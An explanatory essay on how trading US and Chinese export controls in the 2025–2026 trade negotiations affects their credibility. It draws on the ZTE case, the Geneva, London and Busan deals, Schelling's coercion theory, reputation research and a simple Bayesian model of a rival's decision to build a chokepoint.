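# What happens to the credibility of national-security export controls when they are traded in negotiations

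## How export controls work and how they entered trade talks

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or requires government permission to do so. The United States has long used these rules to keep dangerous technology from rivals, and since October 2022 it has used them on a large scale to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. China has built its own controls, the most powerful of which cover rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars, chips and weapons. China dominates the world market for these metals.

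In 2025 each of the two governments began suspending some of its restrictions in return for relief from the other's. American officials had long held that security controls were not negotiable. The exchanges raised the question of how much a control is still worth, to the government that imposes it and to the companies and allies who are supposed to follow it, once that government has traded one away.

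### The legal machinery

Most American controls on civilian goods rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019). The act deals chiefly with dual-use items, which have civilian uses but can also serve military, terrorist or police purposes or contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Weapons themselves fall under a separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act, one of several laws that the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) covers. Shipping a chip overseas is an export, but handing controlled source code to a foreign colleague on a temporary visa in California also counts as an export. The act also covers goods that someone sends from one foreign country to another or passes to a new user within the same country.

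The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods. In its November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the agency describes its mission as advancing security, foreign policy and economic objectives together.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports mainly through licences. It keeps a list of controlled items, and exporters must get a licence before sending one to a destination the rules cover. BIS can grant the licence, attach conditions to it or refuse it, and can later suspend or revoke it. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular kind of sale now needs a licence. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It is the quickest control to impose and the easiest to withdraw because it takes effect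 without any change to the published rules.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the government regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them controlled exports needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. The list grew quickly in the years before the bargaining began. BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. BIS then added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia get around the restrictions imposed on it.

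A foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad. If a foreign factory used certain US technology, software or equipment, BIS can require a licence for the finished product, even when one foreign company sells it to another. BIS claimed authority on this basis over the Dutch firm ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. According to CSIS, it maintained this claim until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls.

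In the 2018 act, Congress limited the use of export controls. Officials may use them only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary to serve certain purposes. They may restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. They may also use controls to significantly further US foreign policy or to meet international obligations. The act also lists other purposes, including stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving the US military's qualitative lead, strengthening the defence industry and promoting human rights. Leverage in trade negotiations is not on the list, but "foreign policy" is a broad term, and a government lawyer could try to justify many uses of controls under it.

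Congress also stated in the act that controls work best when several countries apply them together, and that one country's controls work less well on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere.

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take public comments before the rule takes effect. The act exempts BIS from this requirement, as the law firm Kelley Drye noted in *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS can therefore impose, suspend and restore a control just by publishing a notice, to suit the timetable of a negotiation.

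### The older practice and the ZTE exception

For decades the United States kept its export controls fairly narrow and coordinated them with other governments. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree by consensus on lists of dual-use items, and similar groups deal with missiles, nuclear goods and the ingredients of chemical weapons. According to CSIS, officials never used export controls as bargaining chips. They changed a control when an adversary changed its behaviour, when advances in technology reduced the risk, or when a new threat emerged. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, published in Just Security, similarly says that when China or others raised the subject, American negotiators answered that security measures were not concessions to be traded for commercial ones.

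Governments had begun using export controls for a wider range of purposes well before 2025. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies barred exports to Russia of luxury handbags and clothing as well as inputs for weapons factories. According to Just Security, the luxury-goods ban was meant to inflict economic pain on Russian elites, which governments more often do through sanctions. The Chinese government also saw an economic aim in the American chip controls, which it viewed as an attempt to hold back its technology industry. Biden officials defended them as a way to slow Chinese military modernisation. Still, the American position remained that the controls were not up for negotiation.

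That position had already failed once, in 2018, over ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. ZTE had sold gear containing American parts to Iran and North Korea, in breach of US sanctions. In March 2017 it settled with the US government, accepting a fine of almost $900 million and a seven-year ban on receiving American exports, which BIS agreed to suspend. ZTE then paid full bonuses to the employees behind the illegal sales and misled the Commerce Department about it (Meyer, *Too Many Jobs in China Lost*, 2018). BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018 (Thompson Hine, 2018). Suppliers could no longer send ZTE even common off-the-shelf components, according to a law firm alert, *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Within weeks ZTE told investors that its main operations had stopped.

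On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working together to get ZTE back into business, and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to see to it. He cited the loss of jobs in China. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official who had launched the case, said he was highly confident that no president had ever intervened like this in a law-enforcement matter.

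The Commerce Department announced a new settlement with ZTE on 7 June. ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board, accept a compliance team chosen by BIS and spend ten years on probation. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had deposited the escrow money (Commerce Department, 2018).

Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether relief for ZTE was part of the trade negotiations. When the ban began, the Commerce Department said it was unrelated to any trade action. In May, Fortune (2018) reported that relief for ZTE was taking shape alongside a Chinese offer to drop tariffs on American farm goods, while the White House insisted that the case was a matter of law enforcement. Trump had described the ZTE deal as "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China". Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross denied any connection when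 he announced the settlement. *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal* (Gillison, 2018) included both his denial and reports that China had just offered to buy more American goods. Days later, the White House trade adviser Peter Navarro called the settlement a personal favour to Xi, meant to show goodwill for "bigger efforts". FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal* covered both Ross's and Navarro's statements.

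No official named a concession China had made in exchange for the relief. Senator Chuck Schumer complained that the United States had received nothing in return. Senator Chris Van Hollen objected that the deal did nothing about the security threat ZTE posed (Fortune, 2018).

The ZTE ban was also an unusual export control. BIS had imposed it to punish the company for breaking the rules, and nobody had found that the ordinary parts it blocked were dangerous in Chinese hands. Critics could more easily argue that Trump had undercut a law-enforcement case than that he had bargained away control of a sensitive technology.

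### The bargains of 2025 and 2026

In Trump's second term, the bargaining became open. On 2 April 2025, he announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world. China responded with its own tariffs and added several medium and heavy rare earths to its export control list, so Chinese exporters needed a licence to ship them to any country. Over the next eighteen months, the two governments reached three deals and extended the last one.

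| Date | What each side had imposed | What each side gave up | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2018, ZTE | BIS had cut ZTE off from American parts. | The United States replaced the ban with penalties of $1.4 billion and outside monitoring; no official named a Chinese concession. | Lasting, with ten years' probation for ZTE. |
| 12 May 2025, Geneva | Both sides had raised tariffs sharply, and China had begun licensing rare-earth exports. | Both cut tariffs, and China promised to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures; the United States gave up no export control. | 90 days for the main tariff pause; no term for the countermeasures. |
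| 9–10 June 2025, London | The United States had restricted chip-design software, ethane and other goods, and China was holding back rare earths. | China agreed to license rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls. | CSIS gives no end date; the American software controls had lasted a few weeks. |
| 30 October 2025, Busan | The United States had extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms, and China had announced far wider rare-earth controls. | Each side suspended those measures, along with some tariffs and shipping measures. | One year, to 10 November 2026. |
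| September 2026, extension | The Busan suspensions were about to lapse. | Both sides agreed to keep them in place. | Two months, to 10 January 2027. |

**Geneva.** Of these agreements, Geneva has the clearest record because the two governments issued a joint text. Xinhua's *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) matches the White House's version, *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025). Each side suspended 24 percentage points of its new tariff, kept the remaining 10 and cancelled the increases that had followed. China also agreed to lift or pause the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had adopted against the United States since 2 April. The text does not mention rare earths. American officials took the clause to cover the April licensing rules, but those rules applied to every country, so it was debatable whether they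 counted as countermeasures against the United States.

Around the time of the Geneva meeting, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips, made by the Chinese firm Huawei, "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls. Chinese officials called this a violation of the truce. According to CSIS, China then stopped all rare-earth exports. The Trump administration accused China of failing to deliver what it had promised in Geneva.

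**London.** In late May and early June the United States retaliated with export controls. Over six days BIS sent letters to makers of chip-design software, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, telling them that sales to China now needed a licence. Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip without such software, so there was at least a security argument for the restriction, and Cadence disclosed that BIS had cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use. The United States also restricted exports of ethane, for which the security argument was weaker. Ethane is a component of natural gas used to make plastics, and China can buy it elsewhere. The producer Energy Transfer said that the Commerce Department had justified the restriction by pointing to China's policy of merging civilian and military industry. Loaded tankers sat idle in American ports. The government also revoked or suspended licences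 for some jet-engine technology, nuclear materials and machine tools.

Officials hardly tried to defend these measures publicly as security policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China had used rare earths as leverage and that the United States was "strong enough to annoy you back equally". Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* contrasted this openness with the ZTE affair, and reported that the Commerce Department had imposed some of the measures without telling other agencies that normally take part. The London talks did not cover the long-standing ban on the most advanced AI chips.

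The terms agreed in London on 9 and 10 June are less certain than those agreed in Geneva. Trump announced that China would supply magnets and rare earths "up front" and that the United States would provide "what was agreed to", but he did not say what that was. People familiar with the plan told reporters that the United States would lift at least some of its recent restrictions if China approved the licences that American firms needed. CSIS and Just Security describe the core exchange as China granting rare-earth licences and the United States removing its new controls.

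The accounts differ on what else the deal included. CSIS counts permission to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China among the American concessions, but Chinese officials said the United States had made that decision on its own. CSIS also interprets the deal as committing the United States, at least implicitly, to hold back new export controls, though no such promise from either government is on record. In August, the two governments continued the tariff pause and referred back to the London meeting in another joint text, the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

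**Busan.** The next round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. On 9 October China announced rare-earth export controls modelled in part on American practice. China included its own 50 percent ownership rule and claimed authority over foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi confirmed the outcome in the South Korean city of Busan on 30 October. American officials call the result the Busan agreement, while Chinese officials call it the Kuala Lumpur arrangement.

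The two governments published separate lists of terms that agree on the central exchange. Under both the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and the statement from China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, the United States suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspends the controls it announced on 9 October. In both lists, the United States also cuts the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, by 10 percentage points and delays its larger tariff increase for another year. Both include a one-year pause in American measures against Chinese shipping, but they differ on what China does in return. The White House says China will remove its countermeasures, while MOFCOM says China will suspend them for a year.

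The American list goes further. According to the White House, China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for the benefit of American users and their suppliers, which would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM's statement does not mention these licences or the April 2025 licensing rules. MOFCOM said only that China would suspend the October measures for a year while it would "study and refine specific plans". By the American account, China gave up most of its mineral controls, while by its own account it postponed only the newest ones.

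The two governments' accounts also differ, to a lesser extent, on soybeans. The White House said China had committed to buy at least 12 million metric tons in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. MOFCOM recorded only a consensus on "expanding agricultural product trade" and gave no figure. The White House also said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, which the Chinese list omits. MOFCOM also made claims that the White House did not repeat, including that the United States had made unspecified "positive commitments" on investment.

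BIS carried out its side of the exchange on 10 November. The legal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), does not mention China or any agreement. It describes the suspension as a stay during which the agency would keep evaluating the security interests at stake, and it provides for the rule to return automatically a year later. In Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025), however, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described the pause as part of carrying out the Kuala Lumpur consensus and said the two countries would keep discussing what should follow it.

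On 23 September 2026, with seven weeks of the truce's year left, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox News that the truce would be extended to 10 January 2027. He spoke the day before Trump received Xi in Washington, and said the extra time would let the two sides see what else they could settle, as The Straits Times reported in *US Treasury chief says to extend China trade truce until January*. He also complained that some Chinese deliverables "have not been perfect", according to Yeni Safak's *US and China extend bilateral trade truce through Jan. 10*, but did not say which ones.

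For several days China confirmed only that there was a new "joint arrangement". Its commerce ministry gave the January date on 28 September, a delay that Caracol Radio noted in *China confirma la prórroga de la tregua comercial con Estados Unidos* (2026). The ministry also said it hoped to find "a positive solution on a further extension" through high-level meetings before the end of the year, according to Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10*. Both governments have therefore confirmed the date, but the complaint about Chinese compliance comes only from Bessent.

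In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally extended its stay of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), again without tying the decision to a deal. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that the agency had given no substantive reason, though the dates matched those of the truce. On 9 November, a day before the old deadline, China extended its own suspensions. These covered the October 2025 controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026), as well as port fees, part of its tariffs and measures against named American companies (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity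 list measures*, 2026).

Neither government has repealed the measures it suspended at Busan. The Affiliates Rule comes back into force when its suspension ends, unless BIS extends the suspension again. Despite the earlier extension, BIS issued a new American control on 15 November, the remote-access rule, which requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

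## What makes a control credible

A government can use an export control for denial or for bargaining. A denial control keeps a capability from a rival for as long as the danger lasts. A government imposes a bargaining control, or holds one in reserve, so that it can trade it for something. The American ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips began as a denial control, and no Chinese concession was supposed to end it. The ethane restrictions of mid-2025 were effectively a bargaining control, although the government did not call them one.

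A denial control works best when the rival believes it will stay. Some of its effect does not depend on this belief, since a chipmaker that cannot buy a machine has to go without it. But a rival that expects the control to be lifted has a reason to press for its removal, and suppliers and allied governments that expect the same have less reason to give up sales in the meantime. However, a rival that is sure the control will stay has more reason to develop a substitute.

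A control meant for bargaining works only if the target country believes that concessions could get it lifted. If Chinese officials think the United States will keep a restriction whatever China does, they gain nothing by making concessions.

Problems arise when a government uses the same kind of rule for both security and bargaining. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on security grounds and suspended it six weeks later as part of a bargain. When a government lifts a control as promised, its next offer to lift one becomes easier to believe, but its rival also has more reason to think that the remaining controls are negotiable.

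### Threats and the promise to stop

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to stop an adversary from starting something, from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something.

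A government that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait indefinitely, but one that wants to compel usually has to begin the punishment and keep it going until the other side acts. It must therefore choose a punishment it can bear for that long. The ethane restrictions, for instance, also hurt American producers. Compellence also needs a deadline, and it tends to leave open how much the target must do. An order to "go back" is less clear than an order to "stop" because it doesn't specify how far. The dispute after the Geneva talks over which Chinese measures counted as "countermeasures" involved this kind of ambiguity.

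Every coercive threat also contains an assurance, usually unspoken, that the penalty will stop if the target complies. Schelling's reason was that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A gunman who means to fire whatever happens gives his victim no reason to stand still. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, adds that the victim has to know what the threatener wants and may also need assurance about what the threatener does not want.

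Assurance is easy with deterrence because both sides see the promise kept each day that the adversary stays back and nobody shoots. With compellence, the target has to move first and trust that a second demand will not follow. Schelling thought that little except a long record of keeping one's word could demonstrate in advance that this trust was justified.

A pure denial control is not a coercive threat, because it makes no demand. Pauly (2025) draws the same distinction in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of why threats fail, where "I'm going to kill you" does not count as a coercive threat because the victim can do nothing to satisfy the speaker. The credibility of a denial control depends on commitment, meaning whatever makes it hard for a government to change its mind.

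Schelling argued that a government's commitments depend on one another. The United States defended West Berlin largely because Soviet leaders who saw it give way there would doubt its promises elsewhere. A country can rarely abandon a commitment without making its others less credible. If it could cancel a promise just by announcing it, the promise would not have been credible from the start. On this reasoning, when Washington suspends one security control under pressure, it gives Chinese officials evidence of how firmly it will hold to the controls it has left in place.

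Schelling's Cold War observations about loopholes apply quite well to export controls. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligations as not requiring force, and they did, as the Soviets had probably expected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) always has a similar loophole because it can suspend a rule by publishing a notice. Schelling noted that governments sometimes close such loopholes by writing an obligation into domestic law, as members of Congress have proposed for some chip controls.

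Controls can also lose credibility through erosion. Schelling illustrated this with a child who, told to stay out of the water, sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades. Chip controls are defined by technical thresholds, so they invite requests to sell a product just within the threshold, and then to move the threshold.

Timing also matters. If a government relaxes an export control on its merits in the middle of a trade dispute, outsiders cannot easily tell the technical revision from a concession. The United States had a similar problem with Quemoy, a small island that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. By 1958 American officials might have been glad to drop their commitment to the island, but China kept up enough military pressure to make any withdrawal look like a retreat.

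Schelling wrote about threats of war between nuclear powers, and he argued from logic and well-chosen episodes. Later researchers have tested parts of his argument, and their results only partly support it.

### Why a target may not believe the promise

American threats have worked only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, according to figures Pauly collected. American power makes the threats believable, so weak threats can hardly explain all the failures. One explanation is that targets believe the threat but doubt the assurance that they will be spared if they comply.

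Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argued in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power can make a state's assurances less credible. A strong state can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily make further demands after the target has complied. For its assurances to be believed, it needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and leaving compliant targets alone.

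A survey experiment tested the idea in March 2018 with 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The experiment randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or gone back to press Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat, how likely it was to contest the American military presence even if it got the islands, and how firmly the United States should resist.

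China's military superiority made its threat more believable and its assurance less so, though the effect on the assurance was only about half as large. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable and had no detectable effect on the threat. It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. These effects are modest, and China's record alone accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in answers. The respondents were also ordinary citizens imagining a military confrontation, not trade officials deciding on a licence. Still, the result suggests that a government using bargaining controls can keep its promises to lift penalties without looking any less ready to impose them.

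Pauly is more pessimistic. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise to stop less believable. For example, in 2017 Congress passed a law restricting the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia over its election interference. Such a law makes the penalty look serious, but it also gives the target reason to doubt that the president can end it.

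Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after it complies. The coercer may tie several demands to the same penalty, so that meeting one brings no relief. Other governments, or other parts of the same government, may keep the penalty in place or impose their own. And a concession may reveal something that prompts new demands. His cases are efforts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s expected to remain under sanctions over apartheid even if they gave way on the nuclear question. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that the country could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose to do without the inspectors.

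Pauly's example of a coercer getting around the problem is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The Obama administration separated the nuclear issue from Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and worked out with Iran which sanctions each issue would affect. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), an article on the same case, Pauly treats it as evidence that assurance can be made to work. The United States later withdrew from the deal, and the target of the next American offer will remember that.

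American export controls on China have at least two of the features that Pauly warns about. BIS has put Chinese firms on the Entity List for many different reasons, so a Chinese concession on rare earths does not resolve most of them. And a president who promises relief shares power with Congress and officials who may want the controls for security reasons. The truces also relied on temporary suspensions, which preserve the threat and so give the other side only a weak assurance.

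Assurance may matter less in some disputes than these writers suggest. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus formally model negotiation under the threat of war. In their model, threats are useful in most negotiations because they can win a side better terms within the range both would accept. Assurances become necessary only when the two sides would otherwise go to war. By analogy, two governments that both want a trade deal may settle without much trust, especially if each can restore its controls when the other cheats.

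The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that a country concedes less when it expects frequent future disputes with the other side, because it worries about what each concession does to its reputation and to the balance between them. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), he argued that adversaries therefore often impose sanctions on each other but rarely win concessions. Allies hesitate to use sanctions but can win a good deal when they do. Drezner tested the argument statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and reported strong support for it.

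The United States and China clearly expect more disputes. If Drezner is right, each will impose controls often but gain little by bargaining with them. Officials on both sides will also scrutinise every suspension for what it implies about the next dispute.

### Does backing down damage a reputation?

The argument so far assumes that governments learn from one another's past conduct. Some political scientists doubt that they do, at least when they are judging another government's resolve, meaning its willingness to take risks or accept losses to get its way.

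The best-known sceptic is Daryl Press, whose *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how leaders judged their opponents in European crises of the 1930s and Soviet-American crises of the Cold War. According to *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015), Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. These leaders looked at its military power and at what it had at stake. Among other sceptics, Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no lessons about Europe or East Asia from American behaviour in peripheral regions, and Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances, so they do not expect it to retreat again.

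If the sceptics are right, a government can trade away a control without much lasting harm, because the rival will judge each later dispute by who is stronger and who cares more.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had two objections to this work. First, when a government backs down, others learn how little it values the issue or how much it fears a fight. They include this in their estimate of its interests and may never mention the original episode again. A historian who treats interests and reputation as competing explanations will then credit interests with an effect that reputation produced. Second, they thought the sceptics had studied the wrong stage of a dispute. Leaders attend to fresh news once a crisis is under way, so past conduct should matter most earlier, when a government decides whether to start a confrontation.

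Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, Argentina's foreign minister concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over a colonial question. A researcher who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no trace of this reasoning.

To test the argument, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, including threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and assumed that this reputation faded to nothing over ten years. They then tested whether such countries faced more challenges, accounting for power, distance, alliances, type of government and how many disputes each country got into.

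A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. The effect remained in a different data set and when each pair of countries was compared only with itself over time. It was weaker among onlookers: when the country that had won the earlier concession was excluded, the increase in the chance of a challenge fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. A change of leader made no clear difference, which suggests that a new president would inherit the last one's reputation.

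The effect of backing down depended on the subject of the dispute. A country that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which could have been due to chance. The researchers did not find the same pattern in disputes over a government's policies, and suggested that this category might be too mixed to show one.

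That last result calls for caution here, because an argument over export controls is closer to a policy dispute than to a border dispute. The study also measured military challenges, and countries that yield may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. It gives good reason to think that governments notice when others back down, but much less reason to think that suspending the Affiliates Rule would make China more likely to test the United States over, say, Taiwan. Any lesson China drew would more plausibly be about other export controls.

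The argument continued in the magazine War on the Rocks, where Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo pointed to research on other kinds of promise. Countries that honour their alliances get better terms from later partners, and governments that make concessions to one separatist group tend to face more challenges. A critic replied there in 2016 that the record of American threats did not support the popular claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. But the critic accepted that a state's past behaviour probably affects how potential adversaries see it. The two sides now differed mainly over how far a lesson from one dispute applies to another.

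The evidence closest to export controls concerns American threats of economic sanctions. In *Sending a Message*, Peterson (2013) asked whether a country facing such a threat considers how the United States treated others that had resisted. Researchers had often assumed that empty threats harm a government's reputation, but Peterson noted that they had not examined how later targets responded. Peterson's results indicate that targets do revise their expectations based on whether the United States carried out its earlier threats.

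Peterson's study is closer to the subject than a study of border wars, but it examines threats that the United States did or did not carry out. In 2025 the United States removed controls that it had already imposed, and it got something in return. The United States keeps an assurance if it lifts a penalty after China complies with a demand, but it yields if it lifts a security control to stop China from inflicting pain. The two can look much alike from outside. An observer in Beijing could call the Busan exchange a fair swap or proof that the October rare-earth controls had worked.

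### A worked example

The threats Schelling described relied on armies, but export controls rely on what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article of that name. They argued that global networks of finance and information tend to run through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it if it has the legal and administrative means. The equivalent in a supply chain is a chokepoint, a stage that one country dominates and others cannot soon replace.

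Some chokepoints already exist, while others take money and time to build. A small model with invented figures shows how one concession might affect a rival's decision to build another chokepoint. It does not establish whether China's conduct since 2025 fits this pattern.

Suppose a rival can build a new chokepoint at a cost of 10 and then apply pressure to another government. The rival gains 40 if the government yields and nothing if it refuses. A soft government yields 90 percent of the time, and a firm one 10 percent. The rival does not know which type it faces, but at the start it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the government is soft.

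The chance that the government yields is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. The expected gain is 18 percent of 40, or 7.2, which is less than the cost of 10, so the rival does not build.

Suppose the rival then sees the government give way in another dispute. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the government is soft becomes 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 50 percent. The chance that it will yield next time is also 50 percent, so the expected gain rises to 20 and the rival builds.

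If the government refuses the next demand, the chance that it is soft drops from 50 percent back to 10 percent, because a soft government refuses only 10 percent of the time and a firm one 90 percent. The expected gain returns to 7.2.

| Situation | Chance the government is soft | Chance it yields | Expected gain | Cost | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession yet | 10% | 18% | 7.2 | 10 | Does not build |
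| After one concession | 50% | 50% | 20 | 10 | Builds |
| After one concession, then one refusal | 10% | 18% | 7.2 | 10 | Does not build |
| After one concession, prize cut to 15 | 50% | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | Does not build |
| After two concessions, prize cut to 15 | 90% | 82% | 12.3 | 10 | Builds |
| Chokepoint already exists, no concession yet | 10% | 18% | 7.2 | 1 | Uses it |
| Chokepoint already exists, after one concession | 50% | 50% | 20 | 1 | Uses it |

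With these figures, the rival starts building once it thinks there is more than about a 19 percent chance that the government is soft. Its estimate only has to rise to that level from 10 percent, so it can start building without being convinced that the government is soft.

The government can also reduce what the rival gains from a concession by finding other suppliers or stockpiling. If a concession would be worth only 15 to the rival instead of 40, the rival's expected gain after one earlier concession is 7.5, which is too little to justify building. But after a second concession in a row, the rival would put the chance of a soft government at 90 percent and would build even for the smaller gain.

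Reputation has much less effect when the rival already has a chokepoint. If using it costs only 1, the rival will use it whether or not the government has made a concession. It would do so even if it were certain that the government was firm, because a 10 percent chance of winning 40 is worth 4, which is more than the cost. China had its position in rare earths long before 2025, so on this reasoning a firmer American record would not have kept China from using it. The record could still affect whether China invests in further chokepoints. A refusal restores the old expectations, but a rival that has built a chokepoint in the meantime still has it, and its only remaining cost is that of using it.

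The model assumes that a rival learns a lot about a government from its concession. If Mercer is right, and the rival thinks that any government would have given way under the same pressure, it learns nothing from the concession and the estimate stays at 10 percent. The model also assumes that the government's retaliation does the rival no harm. In practice, using even an existing chokepoint could bring damaging retaliation. The model also leaves out other reasons a rival may build a chokepoint, such as defence or simply the industry's profits.

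The government in the example does not think ahead either. A real government would know that others were watching, and might refuse a demand it would otherwise have met. The example also includes only one rival, whereas in practice allies and companies draw their own conclusions from a concession and may act on them before the rival does.

Finally, the model assumes that a concession lasts. Suppose the rival expects the government to take back half of what it gives. The prize of 40 is then worth 20, and after one concession the expected gain is 10, just enough to cover the cost of building. A government known for going back on its deals is therefore a less attractive target for extortion. It will also find it hard to trade relief from its own controls for concessions, because the other side will not give up much for relief it does not expect to last.

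## The case for keeping security controls out of trade talks

Many former officials, researchers and members of Congress want the United States to return to its old rule of keeping security controls out of trade talks. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Just before the Busan meeting, twelve Senate Democrats urged Trump not to negotiate away national security. The German research institute MERICS warned that trading genuine security interests for economic concessions would set a dangerous precedent.

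Before Trump returned to office, Republicans opposed negotiating with China over export controls. In August 2023 four of them, including the chairs of the House committees on China and foreign affairs, urged Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to repudiate such negotiations, the newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported. Raimondo was considering only a "working group" with Chinese officials. Export Compliance Daily's *Raimondo Should Tell China to Expect More Export Controls, Top Republicans Say* (2023) reported that the four thought even this was naive, because China did not intend to give up the policies that had led to the controls.

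### The steps of the argument

The argument is that if officials restrict a product because it is dangerous in a rival's hands, then lift the restriction in return for something that doesn't reduce the danger, they undercut their own reason for the control.

Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the same two House committees, made this point about Nvidia's H20 chip in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American rules, but the administration restricted it in April 2025 on the grounds that it was helping China develop harmful AI capabilities. In July the administration decided to allow sales again. Lutnick told a reporter that the chips had gone into the trade deal "with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the control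 as a negotiating chip. Yet in June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that he had not approved any control to gain leverage in the trade talks.

According to Krishnamoorthi and Meeks, either the administration was letting China buy dangerous chips for the sake of a trade deal, or it had shut a leading American company out of a market to gain leverage and misled Congress about why.

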